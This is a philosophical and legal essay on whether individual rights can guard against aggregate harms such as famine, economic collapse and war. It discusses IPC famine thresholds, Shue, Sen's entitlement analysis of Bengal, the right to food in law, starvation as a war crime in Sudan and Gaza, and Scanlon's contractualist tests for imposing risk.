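# Can protections for individuals guard against famine, economic collapse and war?

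## What makes a harm aggregate, and what it means to protect an individual

Most legal and moral rights protect people one at a time. A right against assault belongs to a particular person, who can complain when somebody breaches it. Famine, economic collapse and war harm whole populations. Often nobody can say beforehand who will suffer, and it is hard to say afterwards whose act was to blame. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether protections for individuals can guard against harm on that scale, or whether this calls for another approach, such as adding up losses, giving rights to groups, or placing duties on institutions.

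An aggregate harm is one that people describe by its total or its rate in a population, such as a death rate, rather than by what happened to a named person. Famine, for example, has an agreed numerical test.

### The famine test

The test comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies that began in Somalia in 2004 and grades hunger in five phases. The IPC classifies an area, but governments or international agencies make the public declaration of famine (IPC, 2025). A working group in the country first analyses the surveys. If they point to famine, a committee of independent experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks the evidence before anyone confirms the result.

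The thresholds stand in the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). An area is in Famine, the highest phase, when it meets all three:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

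The manual sometimes says "at least" and sometimes "more than", which matters only for an area exactly at the threshold. If the overall death rate falls just short, analysts can instead use a rate above 4 per 10,000 among children under five, as long as the survey's 95% confidence interval for the overall rate includes 2. They leave out deaths from violence, so if soldiers shoot a man on his way to find food, his death is not counted in the rate.

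The death rate is the number of deaths per 10,000 people per day. In a district of 500,000 people, the threshold of two is 100 deaths a day, or 9,000 over ninety days, which is roughly the period that the manual recommends for a mortality survey. Interviewers ask a sample of households who has died, so nobody has to list all 9,000 names. In a sample of 3,000 people, 54 deaths over the ninety days would put the district's estimate at the threshold, and the remaining deaths would be inferred from the sample.

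The IPC uses the word Famine for an area and a separate word, Catastrophe, for a household that is starving. If fewer than a fifth of an area's households are in Catastrophe, the area is not in Famine, even though the condition of those households is just as severe as it would be if it were.

In September 2025 the IPC (2025) classified two places in Sudan, the city of El Fasher and the besieged town of Kadugli, in Famine "with reasonable evidence". This label is for areas where clear evidence shows that two of the three thresholds have been reached and analysts judge that the third probably has too. The IPC estimated that conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were similar to Kadugli's, but it had too little data to classify Dilling. The following year the IPC (2026) found relative improvement in El Fasher and Kadugli. It attributed this largely to starving people having left, which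 can lower a place's rates even if nobody recovers. Some of those who left got better access to food elsewhere.

The choice of threshold is also disputed. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue in *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter in *The Lancet* of February 2026, that a single death rate means different things in different populations. Before October 2023 fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths there would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold, whereas in rural Somalia or South Sudan a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. A district of 500,000 would start from under 5 deaths a day at Gaza's rate and from about 15 at the Somali or South Sudanese rate. They add that deaths rise late. In the occupied Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before mortality rose. This seems a serious criticism of where the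 threshold is set and how late it is reached, but the test would still be an aggregate one, because the earlier signs they want to collect, such as falling birthweights, are also measured across a population.

### Claim-rights and the separateness of persons

A famine classification does not oblige anyone to act. The IPC manual warns that the needed action may not follow, because others make the decisions.

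A claim-right, by contrast, is held by one party and places a duty on another, who wrongs the holder by breaching it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard account of this pairing in 1913. Suppose that a woman in a besieged town has a claim-right that the commander outside it not block her food. If he turns back the trucks, he wrongs her, and she can demand that he stop, seek a remedy, or forgive him. A death rate doesn't identify anyone who could make such a claim. In a district of 500,000 people, a single death in a day is a rate of 0.02 per 10,000, too small for a survey to detect, but if the commander caused that death in breach of his duty, he has still fully wronged the victim. Conversely, a crop failure that nobody could have prevented might push a district over all three thresholds without anyone having wronged anyone.

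The usual reason for valuing this kind of protection is that persons are separate. John Rawls made this argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) against utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one with the greatest total welfare. One person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the person who suffers is also the person who gains. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses fell within one life. But when one man loses his farm so that a thousand others can have slightly cheaper bread, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain, and the thousand small gains do not compensate him. Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there is no social being that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people, some of whom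 are used by others. On this view, no one may be treated as a mere part of a total, and claim-rights prevent that treatment.

The separateness of people is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable, but a further argument is needed to show that numbers should not count. A lifeboat captain who steers towards five swimmers instead of one can agree that all six are separate people. He may think that each of the five matters and that there are more of them. Similarly, the 100 deaths a day in the district are an aggregate only in the way officials describe them, since each person who dies loses a whole life.

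### Five features that come apart

Harm is diffuse when its causes, its victims or both are spread so widely that it is hard to link any single act to any single victim. People who worry about "diffuse, aggregate harm" usually have several things in mind at once, and at least five are worth separating because a protection that fails against one may work well against another.

Some harms have victims whom nobody can name in advance. If a vaccine kills one recipient in 100,000 and a programme vaccinates a million people, about ten will die, and no doctor can say which ten. But the losses are not correlated, because one recipient's reaction doesn't make anyone else's more likely, so the toll will usually be between five and fifteen. The cause isn't spread over many agents either, because one agency runs the programme. That agency can set aside money beforehand for whoever turns out to need it.

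A harm can have a great many victims without being aggregate. Suppose a government strips 200,000 people of their citizenship by a single decree, using a register that lists their names and addresses. Each of them has an ordinary claim against an obvious defendant. The main difficulty is whether the courts are willing to hear these claims and have enough judges to do so.

Correlated losses, which strike everyone in a group or no one, can involve only a few identifiable people. Three climbers on one rope may all fall or all get home, and their families know exactly who they are. Many agents can also jointly cause a harm that falls on one person. When forty farms along a river each draw a little more water, the one farmer at the bottom of the valley can lose his crop. He knows that he is the victim, but no neighbour's pumping made the difference on its own.

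The remaining feature is damage to shared conditions, which everyone relies on but nobody owns. If a few officials stuff the ballot boxes in an election their candidate would have won anyway, no voter ends up with a different government or a smaller income, but everyone has lost an election they could trust.

Famines tend to combine these features, though in varying proportions. UN News, in *Sudan*, reported in October 2026 that drought covered more than half of the country, a correlated loss on a national scale, and quoted the Famine Review Committee as saying that "Famine is the collapse of systems". Nearly 19.5 million people, 41% of the population, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse between February and May, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026), and at the end of November UN agencies still saw a risk of famine in 13 areas. Some of the causes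 can be traced to particular actors. No single actor controls fuel prices or the weather, but commanders are responsible for sieges, and the Los Angeles Times' *Famine is gripping two regions of war-torn Sudan* (2025) names the force that cut off El Fasher for 18 months.

### Identified people, statistical victims and their complaints

The distinction between people we can pick out in advance and people we can't goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *The life you save may be your own* (Schelling, 1968) compares two appeals for money. In one, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, and donations swamp the post office. In the other, Massachusetts needs a sales tax or its hospitals will deteriorate, causing "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", and few people offer money. The girl is an identified person: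 someone who can be picked out, before the choice is made, as the one it will harm or help. The patients who will die in the worse hospitals are statistical victims, people who will predictably be harmed but whom nobody can pick out in advance.

A victim can count as identified even when we know very little about them. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, contrasts Jessica McClure, who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations, with the children who will fall into wells next year unless the wells are capped better. He points out that we need not know a victim's name, and that a stranger lying injured in a wrecked car is identified enough. Some experiments suggest that even less information is needed. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, describes studies in which people gave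 more when the recipients had already been chosen than when they had not, although the givers knew they would never learn anything else about the recipients. Whether identified people deserve this priority is a separate and disputed question.

Żuradzki also divides unidentified victims into three groups. Some can be identified afterwards, like the ten whom the vaccine kills. Others cannot be identified only because we know too little, although there is a fact about who they are. For the third group there may be no such fact. He suggests it is reasonable to assume, after a mass vaccination, that nothing determines which particular people would have died without it. He reserves the word "statistical" for such cases, although it is commonly used for all three groups. The distinction matters for giving victims a right to sue, because a court can wait until a victim is identified but can do nothing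 for one whom no fact could ever single out.

In this literature, a complaint is a person's objection to an act or policy, and its strength depends on how much that person stands to lose. A risk can be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the harms people end up suffering. In the vaccine example, suppose the disease would have killed one person in 1,000. Ex ante, the vaccine lowers everyone's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so nobody seems to have a complaint. Ex post, ten people who might have lived are dead, and each has lost as much as a person can lose. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone proposing a theory that protects individuals has to specify which one they are using.

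Aggregation is adding the harms or complaints of different people so that many smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. In Schelling's sales tax example, the tax costs each taxpayer a few dollars, but without it some patients die. The tax is easily justified if we compare one taxpayer's complaint with one patient's. But if we add the taxpayers' complaints together, a large enough number of them could in principle outweigh a patient's death. People appeal to the separateness of persons to resist this kind of result.

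### The main positions

Defenders of individual rights hold that famine, collapse and war are made up of wrongs to particular people, and that enforcing those people's rights would prevent most of the harm. Contractualists following T. M. Scanlon think an act is permitted only if it fits principles that no individual could reasonably reject. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by the harm people end up suffering (ex post). Aggregationists would add up the harm to everyone and choose the policy with the lowest total. Supporters of limited aggregation would add up only those complaints that are serious enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. Supporters of collective rights think a people, a minority or humanity as a whole can hold a claim that does not reduce to the separate claims of its members. Institutionalists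 would give states, regulators and firms duties to keep the system itself safe, whoever its failure would harm.

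## The case that individual rights already cover these harms

Defenders of individual rights think these rights can protect people before anyone knows who a famine's victims will be. Everyone in a district can hold a right to food now, and that right can oblige others to take precautions before people go hungry. Famine is a demanding test of this idea because some famines result from a siege and others from a change in prices alone.

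### Shue's argument for a right to subsistence

The American philosopher Henry Shue made this case in *Basic Rights*, first published in 1980. He defines a right as a justified demand that society guarantee a person's actual enjoyment of something against "standard threats", meaning common and serious dangers that people know how to reduce. A right to physical security therefore requires a law against assault and also police and courts, which a town has to pay for before anyone knows who will be attacked. A town without police fails every resident, including those who are never attacked.

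Shue extended this from security to food. With the steps written out, the argument is:

1. Everyone has a right to something. (It doesn't matter what.)
2. People cannot enjoy any right, as a right, unless they also have certain other things.
3. If people have a right to something, they also have a right to whatever they need in order to enjoy it as a right.
4. Physical security and subsistence are both things that people need in order to enjoy any right.

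It follows that everyone has a right to subsistence. Shue's definition of subsistence, which Nickel quotes in *Poverty and rights*, covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and "minimal preventative health care".

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Suppose a labourer has the right to attend political meetings, but his landlord controls his family's only source of food. The landlord can keep him at home by threatening to cut it off. Shue thought that every right is insecure in this way for people who cannot count on eating. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, notes that some critics deny there is any such basic right, and that one of them, Thomas Pogge, offers a counterexample. It isn't hard to construct one. A prison might reliably protect its inmates from torture but underfeed them, and it would be odd to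 say they lack that protection. This seems to me a fair objection to the claim that no right can survive hunger, but a weaker premise would serve the defender nearly as well. If hunger makes most rights easy to take away, anyone who cares about those rights has a strong reason to guarantee food.

Shue then matched every basic right with three duties: to avoid depriving people, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to aid those who have been deprived anyway. In a siege, the attacking commander has a duty to let food trucks through. If he refuses, whoever can stop him has a duty to protect the town, and somebody has a duty to feed the people who have already run out of food.

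These duties fall on both sides of the usual division between "negative" rights, which only require others to hold back, and "positive" rights, which require them to provide something. *Basic goods as basic rights*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, credits Shue with showing that this division is illogical. That goes a little far, since leaving a farmer's grain alone is still different from giving him some. Shue argued that a right to security and a right to food both require others to hold back in some ways and provide something in others.

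One of Shue's examples shows why the duty to protect matters. In a poor village, the largest landowner grows about a quarter of the black beans on the local market and hires six men in the busy seasons. A company from the capital offers him a secure income for growing flowers for export, and equipment that lets him manage with two men. Other large landowners in the region sign the same contract. The price of beans soars, four labourers lose their jobs, and their children become severely malnourished. Nobody has stolen anything or meant any harm. Shue thought the village needed institutions that would stop such contracts from destroying people's livelihoods, or would provide for the families if they did. He did not conclude that the landowner should have turned the contract down out of kindness.

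### How people starve when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen found the same mechanism in real famines. He described it in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977) and at greater length in his book *Poverty and Famines* (1981).

Sen began with a person's endowment, which is everything she owns, including her ability to work. She can eat what she grows, sell her goods or labour and buy food, or draw on whatever the state owes her. Her entitlement is the set of bundles of goods she could legally obtain in these ways. If no bundle contains enough food, she will starve unless someone gives her food or she steals it. This can happen because her endowment shrinks, as when drought kills a herder's cattle. It can also happen while her endowment stays the same, because wages fall, jobs disappear or food prices rise, and a change in other people's incomes may be enough to cause it.

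Suppose 200 families live in a district where 400 kilograms of rice reach the market each day. Half the families work on farms and half in a munitions factory. Each family earns 8 coins a day, spends it all on rice, and needs 1.5 kilograms a day to stay healthy. Together they spend 1,600 coins a day, so rice costs 4 coins a kilogram and every family buys 2 kilograms. Then war breaks out and the factory triples its wages to 24 coins. Daily spending rises to 3,200 coins, the price doubles to 8, and a farm family's wage now buys only 1 kilogram. The farm families begin to starve, although the market still receives 100 kilograms a day more than the district needs.

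Cash relief would solve this. If the government gave each farm family 6.4 coins a day, the extra spending would push the price up to 9.6 coins a kilogram, and the family's 14.4 coins would buy exactly 1.5 kilograms. But if a bad harvest had also cut the supply to 280 kilograms, even an equal division would leave each family with 1.4 kilograms, and no amount of cash would be enough unless somebody brought in rice from outside.

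Economists still argue about which of these situations Bengal was in during 1943, when between two and three million people died. Sen calculated that that year's rice supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Peter Bowbrick, one of his most persistent critics, writes in *Professor Sen's version* that Sen's central comparison was with 1941, a year without famine. Sen held that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, or about 9% more per head. He attributed the famine to wartime inflation and speculation, which raised prices far beyond what rural labourers earned. Sharecroppers, who were paid in rice, fared better than labourers, who were paid in cash. Residents of Calcutta had subsidised rations, and most of those who died on the city's streets had come from the countryside.

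Sen's critics think there was too little rice. Sen relied on official crop estimates, which were poor, and a cyclone and a fungal disease had struck the main crop of late 1942. The plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan reported in 1973 that the disease had caused very heavy losses in trial plots at two Bengal research stations. Bowbrick, in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, writes that farm wages fell while people paid four to twenty times the normal price for food, on which they usually spent perhaps 90% of their income. Even at four times the normal price, a family with an unchanged income that spent it all on food could buy only 28% of what it usually ate. He also cites anthropologists at Calcutta University who thought that the famine had affected more than two thirds of the population. If they were right, food probably wasn't plentiful, because everyone else would have had to eat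 or hoard an enormous amount.

I think the critics have shown that Sen's supply figures are too uncertain to rule out a serious shortage. This matters for relief, as the district with 280 kilograms shows. It matters less for the argument about rights, since even in a real shortage people's claims on food determined who went without. Calcutta's residents had a guaranteed ration, and the labourers outside had none. No one had to break the law for these deaths to occur. As Sen wrote at the end of *Poverty and Famines*, "Starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". A defender of rights can agree, and add that people therefore need a right to food as well as rights over whatever property they have.

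Sen acknowledged that his approach is less suited to looting and other violations of people's legal entitlements. Sieges can involve such violations. During the siege of El Fasher in the summer of 2025, sorghum and millet prices there more than doubled each month, while food prices in the rest of Sudan stabilised or fell, according to the IPC. As in the munitions district, a labourer would have seen food prices rise faster than wages, but the cause was the besieging army.

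### Does democracy prevent famine?

Sen also made the bolder claim that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines rarely affect more than 5 to 10% of a population, so the hungry usually cannot win an election on their own. He thought that newspapers and opposition parties help them by turning their suffering into a scandal for which the majority will punish the government.

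His main evidence is India, which had repeated famines under British rule but no comparable one after independence in 1947, although it stayed very poor for decades. When drought ruined successive harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government paid nearly five million people to work at the peak. Those wages did roughly what the cash payment does in the example above. China lost perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Officials had reported harvests that didn't exist, and no newspaper could correct them. Sen notes that the leadership at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that death rates in that famine were higher in the provinces that produced more food per head. They attribute this to a procurement system that set quotas in advance and could not adjust when harvests fell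 short.

Comparing two countries can't separate the effect of elections from that of the press, so studies within India are more informative. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) followed 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992 and measured how much each government increased food distribution and disaster relief when crops failed. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile for circulation, the rise was 2.28%. Governments also responded more strongly where they faced more electoral pressure. However, the study measures relief rather than deaths, and states with high newspaper circulation differ from other states in ways that are hard to control for.

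Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2009) compared famine deaths across countries. They argued that even an elected government can have political reasons to do nothing, for example when a famine affects few of its people, so they expected democracies to have fewer famine deaths but not zero. Several cases fit this argument. In Malawi, which had held multiparty elections since 1994, the authorities sold off the grain reserve before the famine of 2002. Common estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to three thousand, and some researchers put them far higher. In Niger in 2005, the elected president publicly denied that there was a famine. Sen's defenders can answer that these were new and weak democracies, or that too few people died for the famines to count as substantial. Both replies are reasonable, but they make Sen's claim harder to test, since a critic may suspect that any democracy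 that has a famine will be judged not to have been functioning.

Sudan in 1988 is a more serious counterexample. The country had an elected government and a lively press in Khartoum. Militias armed by the government raided Dinka communities in the south-west, and perhaps 250,000 people died of hunger and disease. Alex de Waal discusses the case in *Famine Crimes* (1997) and argues that preventing famine depends on a political contract between rulers and people, which can leave some groups out. Most voters in Khartoum did not treat the starvation of the Dinka as a reason to bring down the government.

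Information sometimes helps against famine even without elections. Bengal's people could not vote out the British authorities in 1943, but relief expanded after *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, defied official pressure and published photographs of the dying. Kenya, then a one-party state, avoided famine in the drought of 1984 by importing grain early. The evidence suggests that reliable information plays a large part in starting relief, while elections let voters punish a government that ignores what it knows. Neither is much help to a group whose deaths the public will tolerate. Rights should matter most to such a group, because people do not lose them when they become unpopular.

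Democracy has done less about ordinary hunger than about famine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's normal death rate was so far above China's that the difference caused as many additional deaths about every eight years as the Chinese famine had. Voters did not punish governments for these deaths because they were never news. On Shue's account, chronic malnutrition violates the right to subsistence just as a famine does.

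### The right to food in law

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, already contains much of what Shue wanted. In Article 11, states recognise everyone's right to adequate food and the "fundamental right of everyone to be free from hunger". But under Article 2 each state promises only to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving these rights progressively, which lawyers call progressive realisation. This allows for poor countries that can't feed everyone overnight, but it also gives a negligent government an excuse. Shue objects to similar wording in an endnote to *Basic Rights*, where he gives the promise of food and shelter "when resources are available" as an example of "fudging the issue".

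The UN committee that monitors the covenant tried to limit the excuse in 1990 by declaring a minimum core of duties. If a significant number of people lack essential food, the committee presumes that the state is in breach unless it can show that it made every effort to use all the resources it had. In 1999 the committee divided the duty on food into duties to respect, protect and fulfil, which closely resemble Shue's three. A protocol in force since 2013 lets individuals complain to the committee, but only against states that have accepted it, and the committee cannot compel a government to comply.

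Domestic courts can do more. In 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties invoked the constitutional right to life in a petition to India's Supreme Court. People were reportedly starving in Rajasthan while the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain in storage. In November that year the court ordered the states to serve cooked meals in government primary schools and turned several existing food programmes into legal entitlements. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that gives about two thirds of the population a right to subsidised grain. Because the school meals order covered every child in those schools, any of them could claim a meal, and the judges did not need to identify which children would otherwise have starved. This is probably the best evidence that individual rights can protect statistical victims, although it happened in a country with a functioning state, large grain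 stocks and judges whom the government broadly obeyed.

### Starvation as a crime

A different part of the law covers war. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of "objects indispensable to their survival", which includes wilfully blocking relief. Prosecutors have to prove the deprivation and the intent, but not that anyone died. So the crime has no threshold like the IPC's death rate, and a commander can commit it long before a survey would find a famine.

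The International Criminal Court's war crime of starving civilians originally covered only wars between states. In 2019 the court's member states extended it to civil wars, but the amendment binds only those that ratify it. Sudan never joined the court, but the court has jurisdiction in Darfur because the UN Security Council referred the situation there in 2005. The IPC found famine in 2025 in El Fasher, which is in Darfur, and in Kadugli, which is in South Kordofan, outside the referral.

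The Security Council dealt with hunger in war more generally in Resolution 2417, which it adopted unanimously in 2018. The Council condemned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and asked the Secretary-General to report quickly whenever conflict threatens to cause famine. This early-warning system addresses the information problem that Sen identified in China. However, a starving person cannot use the resolution to bring a claim, and the Council's members can choose not to act on a warning.

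### What the law did in the famines since 2024

The IPC's Famine Review Committee confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Sudan, in August 2024. A year later the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate, and then in El Fasher and Kadugli. With famine in both Gaza and Sudan, 2025 was the first year in the ten editions of the *Global Report on Food Crises* with famine in two separate places, according to a press release published by Zawya, *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). The report's publishers attribute the famines mainly to conflict and restrictions on aid. In Sudan, 98% of the 375,000 people whom the IPC placed in Catastrophe in September 2025 were in Greater Darfur and Greater Kordofan, where active conflict and restricted access had sharply worsened conditions.

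This supports the case for rights, because when armed men cut off food, someone has breached the duty to avoid depriving people, and we often know who. In May 2026 the Famine Review Committee wrote in the IPC's report that the targeted destruction of markets, clinics and water points in the Dar Zaghawa region of North Darfur was "depriving the population of objects indispensable for their survival". This is almost the wording of the Rome Statute, though the committee was describing conditions and not judging anyone's intent.

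But enforcement can fail or come decades late. In June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, end the siege of El Fasher, but the siege continued until the group took the city in October 2025. That same month the ICC convicted its first defendant over Darfur, a militia leader, for crimes he committed in 2003 and 2004.

Gaza has produced more litigation. In March 2024 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered Israel to ensure that food and other aid reached Gaza without obstruction. On 21 November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges including starvation as a method of warfare. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that civilians, including children, had died of malnutrition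 and dehydration, but they did not have enough evidence to establish extermination, a crime that involves killing on a large scale. Nine months later, the IPC classified 514,000 people, nearly a quarter of the Palestinians in Gaza, as living in famine (Reuters, *Gaza no longer has famine, says global hunger monitor*, 2025). The experts called this famine "man-made", according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Israel disputed the IPC's finding and rejects the ICC's jurisdiction.

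The criminal case has moved slowly since. In October 2025 the judges refused to let Israel appeal against their decision to keep the warrants in force, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's appeal bid over arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant*. Two months later the appeals chamber also rejected a challenge to the investigation itself, according to TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's bid to block Gaza probe*. Judges must confirm the charges before any trial, but twenty-one months after the warrants the prosecutors had not asked them to. *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026), on the law blog Opinio Juris, saw no sign that they intended to. In July 2026 Netanyahu's plane crossed the airspace of several ICC member states on its way to Washington, according to Mark Kersten's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026) in Justice in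 Conflict.

Even so, UN agencies announced in December 2025, ten weeks after a ceasefire, that no part of Gaza was still in famine. The UN (2025) credited the truce and better access for aid and trade. People began to recover once food came in, which is good evidence that deprivation had been sustaining the famine. It is much weaker evidence that the courts helped, because the ceasefire came from negotiations and there is no clear sign that the warrants brought it closer. The recovery is also insecure. In a snapshot based on data up to June, the IPC (2026) warned that aid had been declining since February and estimated 74,200 cases of acute malnutrition over twelve months, 11,400 of them severe.

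### A right to food and nobody in particular to provide it

A defender can fairly reply that murder also continues despite the right to life, and that failing to arrest a suspect does not show that he had no duty. But this reply only works for duties that belong to someone in particular, such as the commander's duty to let the trucks through. The duty to aid does not belong to anyone in particular, even though every hungry person may have a right to aid.

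Sudan's government has the first duty to feed its people, but it is a party to the war and does not control the whole country, so much of the burden falls on foreign donors. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) reports that funding for food and nutrition in the five worst hunger hotspots, including Sudan, fell by 62%, from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. By August 2026, only 26% of the Sudanese children expected to need treatment for severe malnutrition with medical complications had received it, UN News reported, and as many as two thirds of such children may die without it. Each donor can say that the others could have paid. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected that a right to food is incomplete until someone assigns the matching duties.

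The same difficulty arises with climate change. Belic, Wewerinke-Singh and Meijers (2024), in *Human Rights and Climate Change*, report that some scholars think rights-based climate policy runs into trouble because people usually understand human rights as claims that individuals hold against identifiable agents, whereas many agents cause climate change together. The editors are more hopeful. They appeal to what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the dynamism of rights, their capacity to create new duties when new threats appear. A defender of individual rights could similarly say that a child's right to treatment already gives governments a reason to agree on who will pay.

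Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that Shue's premises imply a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that the same premises support. That conclusion seems avoidable, because a treaty fixing each rich country's share of famine relief would assign the duty without creating a world police force. But no such treaty exists, so if a child in Darfur who has a right to treatment dies because the clinic ran out of money, it is unclear which foreign government, if any, wronged her by not paying.

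## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

Even when everyone knows who is responsible, a right not to be killed doesn't settle how much risk other people may impose. A health ministry that vaccinates a whole country can be almost sure that the vaccine will kill somebody. An aid agency that sends thousands of food trucks through crowded towns can expect one of them to hit a pedestrian. If the right forbade every act that will predictably kill someone, both would have to stop, and far more people would die. Contractualism is the most developed attempt to say which of these risks are acceptable while still justifying them to each person who bears them.

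### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it. To apply the test, we ask how heavily a principle burdens the person who does worst under it, and then ask the same about the alternatives. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it puts on her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

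Her objection must also be personal. She can object to what the principle does to anyone in her position, but she can't add her neighbours' losses to her own. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the individualist restriction. Scanlon wanted morality to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Any single viewer's disappointment is trivial beside Jones's pain, and the viewers' disappointments can't be added together, so the station must free him even if a billion people are watching. Scanlon let numbers count only when the strongest objections on both sides are equally strong. For example, a rescuer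 who can save either one stranger or two should save the two.

### A vaccine that every child has reason to prefer

Jones's case is easy to judge because everyone knows what will happen to whom. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) asked what contractualists should do when nobody knows this. He used a pair of cases called Mass Vaccination, which Rüger (2018) combines into one in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In the combined case, a virus will kill a million children unless a government gives all of them one of three vaccines.

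| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex post | Strongest complaint ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | Death | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whose names the government knows will die | Death | Certain death |

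About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2. They might all survive, but the probability of that is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

An ex post contractualist judges a policy by how people will end up. Under Vaccine 2, some child will die who could have lived with a paralysed leg, and her complaint is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg. On this view, the government must choose Vaccine 1, and a million children will need crutches for life.

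The ex ante test discounts each child's complaint by the chance that she will be harmed. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Every child scores 8 with Vaccine 1 and has an expected score of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, with Vaccine 2, so no child has any reason to object to Vaccine 2. This result hardly depends on how bad a paralysed leg is, since Vaccine 2 would still be better for every child if a life with one scored 9.98. With Vaccine 3, however, a thousand particular children have an expected score of 0. On both tests the government must choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

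Frick's main argument for the ex ante test begins with a single patient. Suppose Ann were the only child with the virus. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. If a second child fell ill with the same odds, Ann's situation would not change, and the second child's guardian would make the same choice. We can keep adding children until there are a million, and their interests never conflict. If officials choose Vaccine 2, they can tell the parents of a child who died that they did what was best for her given everything anyone knew at the time. They could not say this to any family if they had chosen Vaccine 1. Scanlon defended the ex post test in 1998, but Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

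The argument leaves open what the government owes those parents. If the government has already justified the vaccine to their daughter, it isn't obvious that it owes them anything more, although many countries compensate people injured by vaccines. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises the ex ante test on this point.

### What the ex ante test costs

Suikkanen retells a case that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau devised in 1998 as a challenge to the ex ante test. A war has just ended, and a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which will certainly injure one of them. Only one villager can work the detector, and she is weak and knows that going out in the bad weather will give her pneumonia. The mine would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia. Each labourer's risk is 1%, so each has an ex ante complaint a tenth as strong as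 hers, and the test permits her to stay home. Reibetanz Moreau objects that one labourer will be injured, and that not knowing which one is a poor reason to discount his complaint.

The same thing happens when lives are at stake on both sides. In one of Frick's own cases, a miner is trapped by a collapse, and the rescue would use up money that could make the mine safer for the hundred other miners. The safety work would cut each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. The ex ante test requires the rescue, because the trapped miner faces almost certain death and each of the others loses only a two-point reduction in risk. That may seem right with a hundred other miners, but the test still requires the rescue with a million, when the safety work would save 20,000 lives, because no individual miner's complaint is any stronger.

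Frick accepts that this goes too far. He answers that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that a great enough loss of life can override what we owe to the trapped miner. Rüger replies that a defender of the ex post test could say the same about Vaccine 1, since a million paralysed legs are also a very great loss. If both sides may appeal to the total loss whenever their own test gives a bad answer, it is hard to say what the tests are for.

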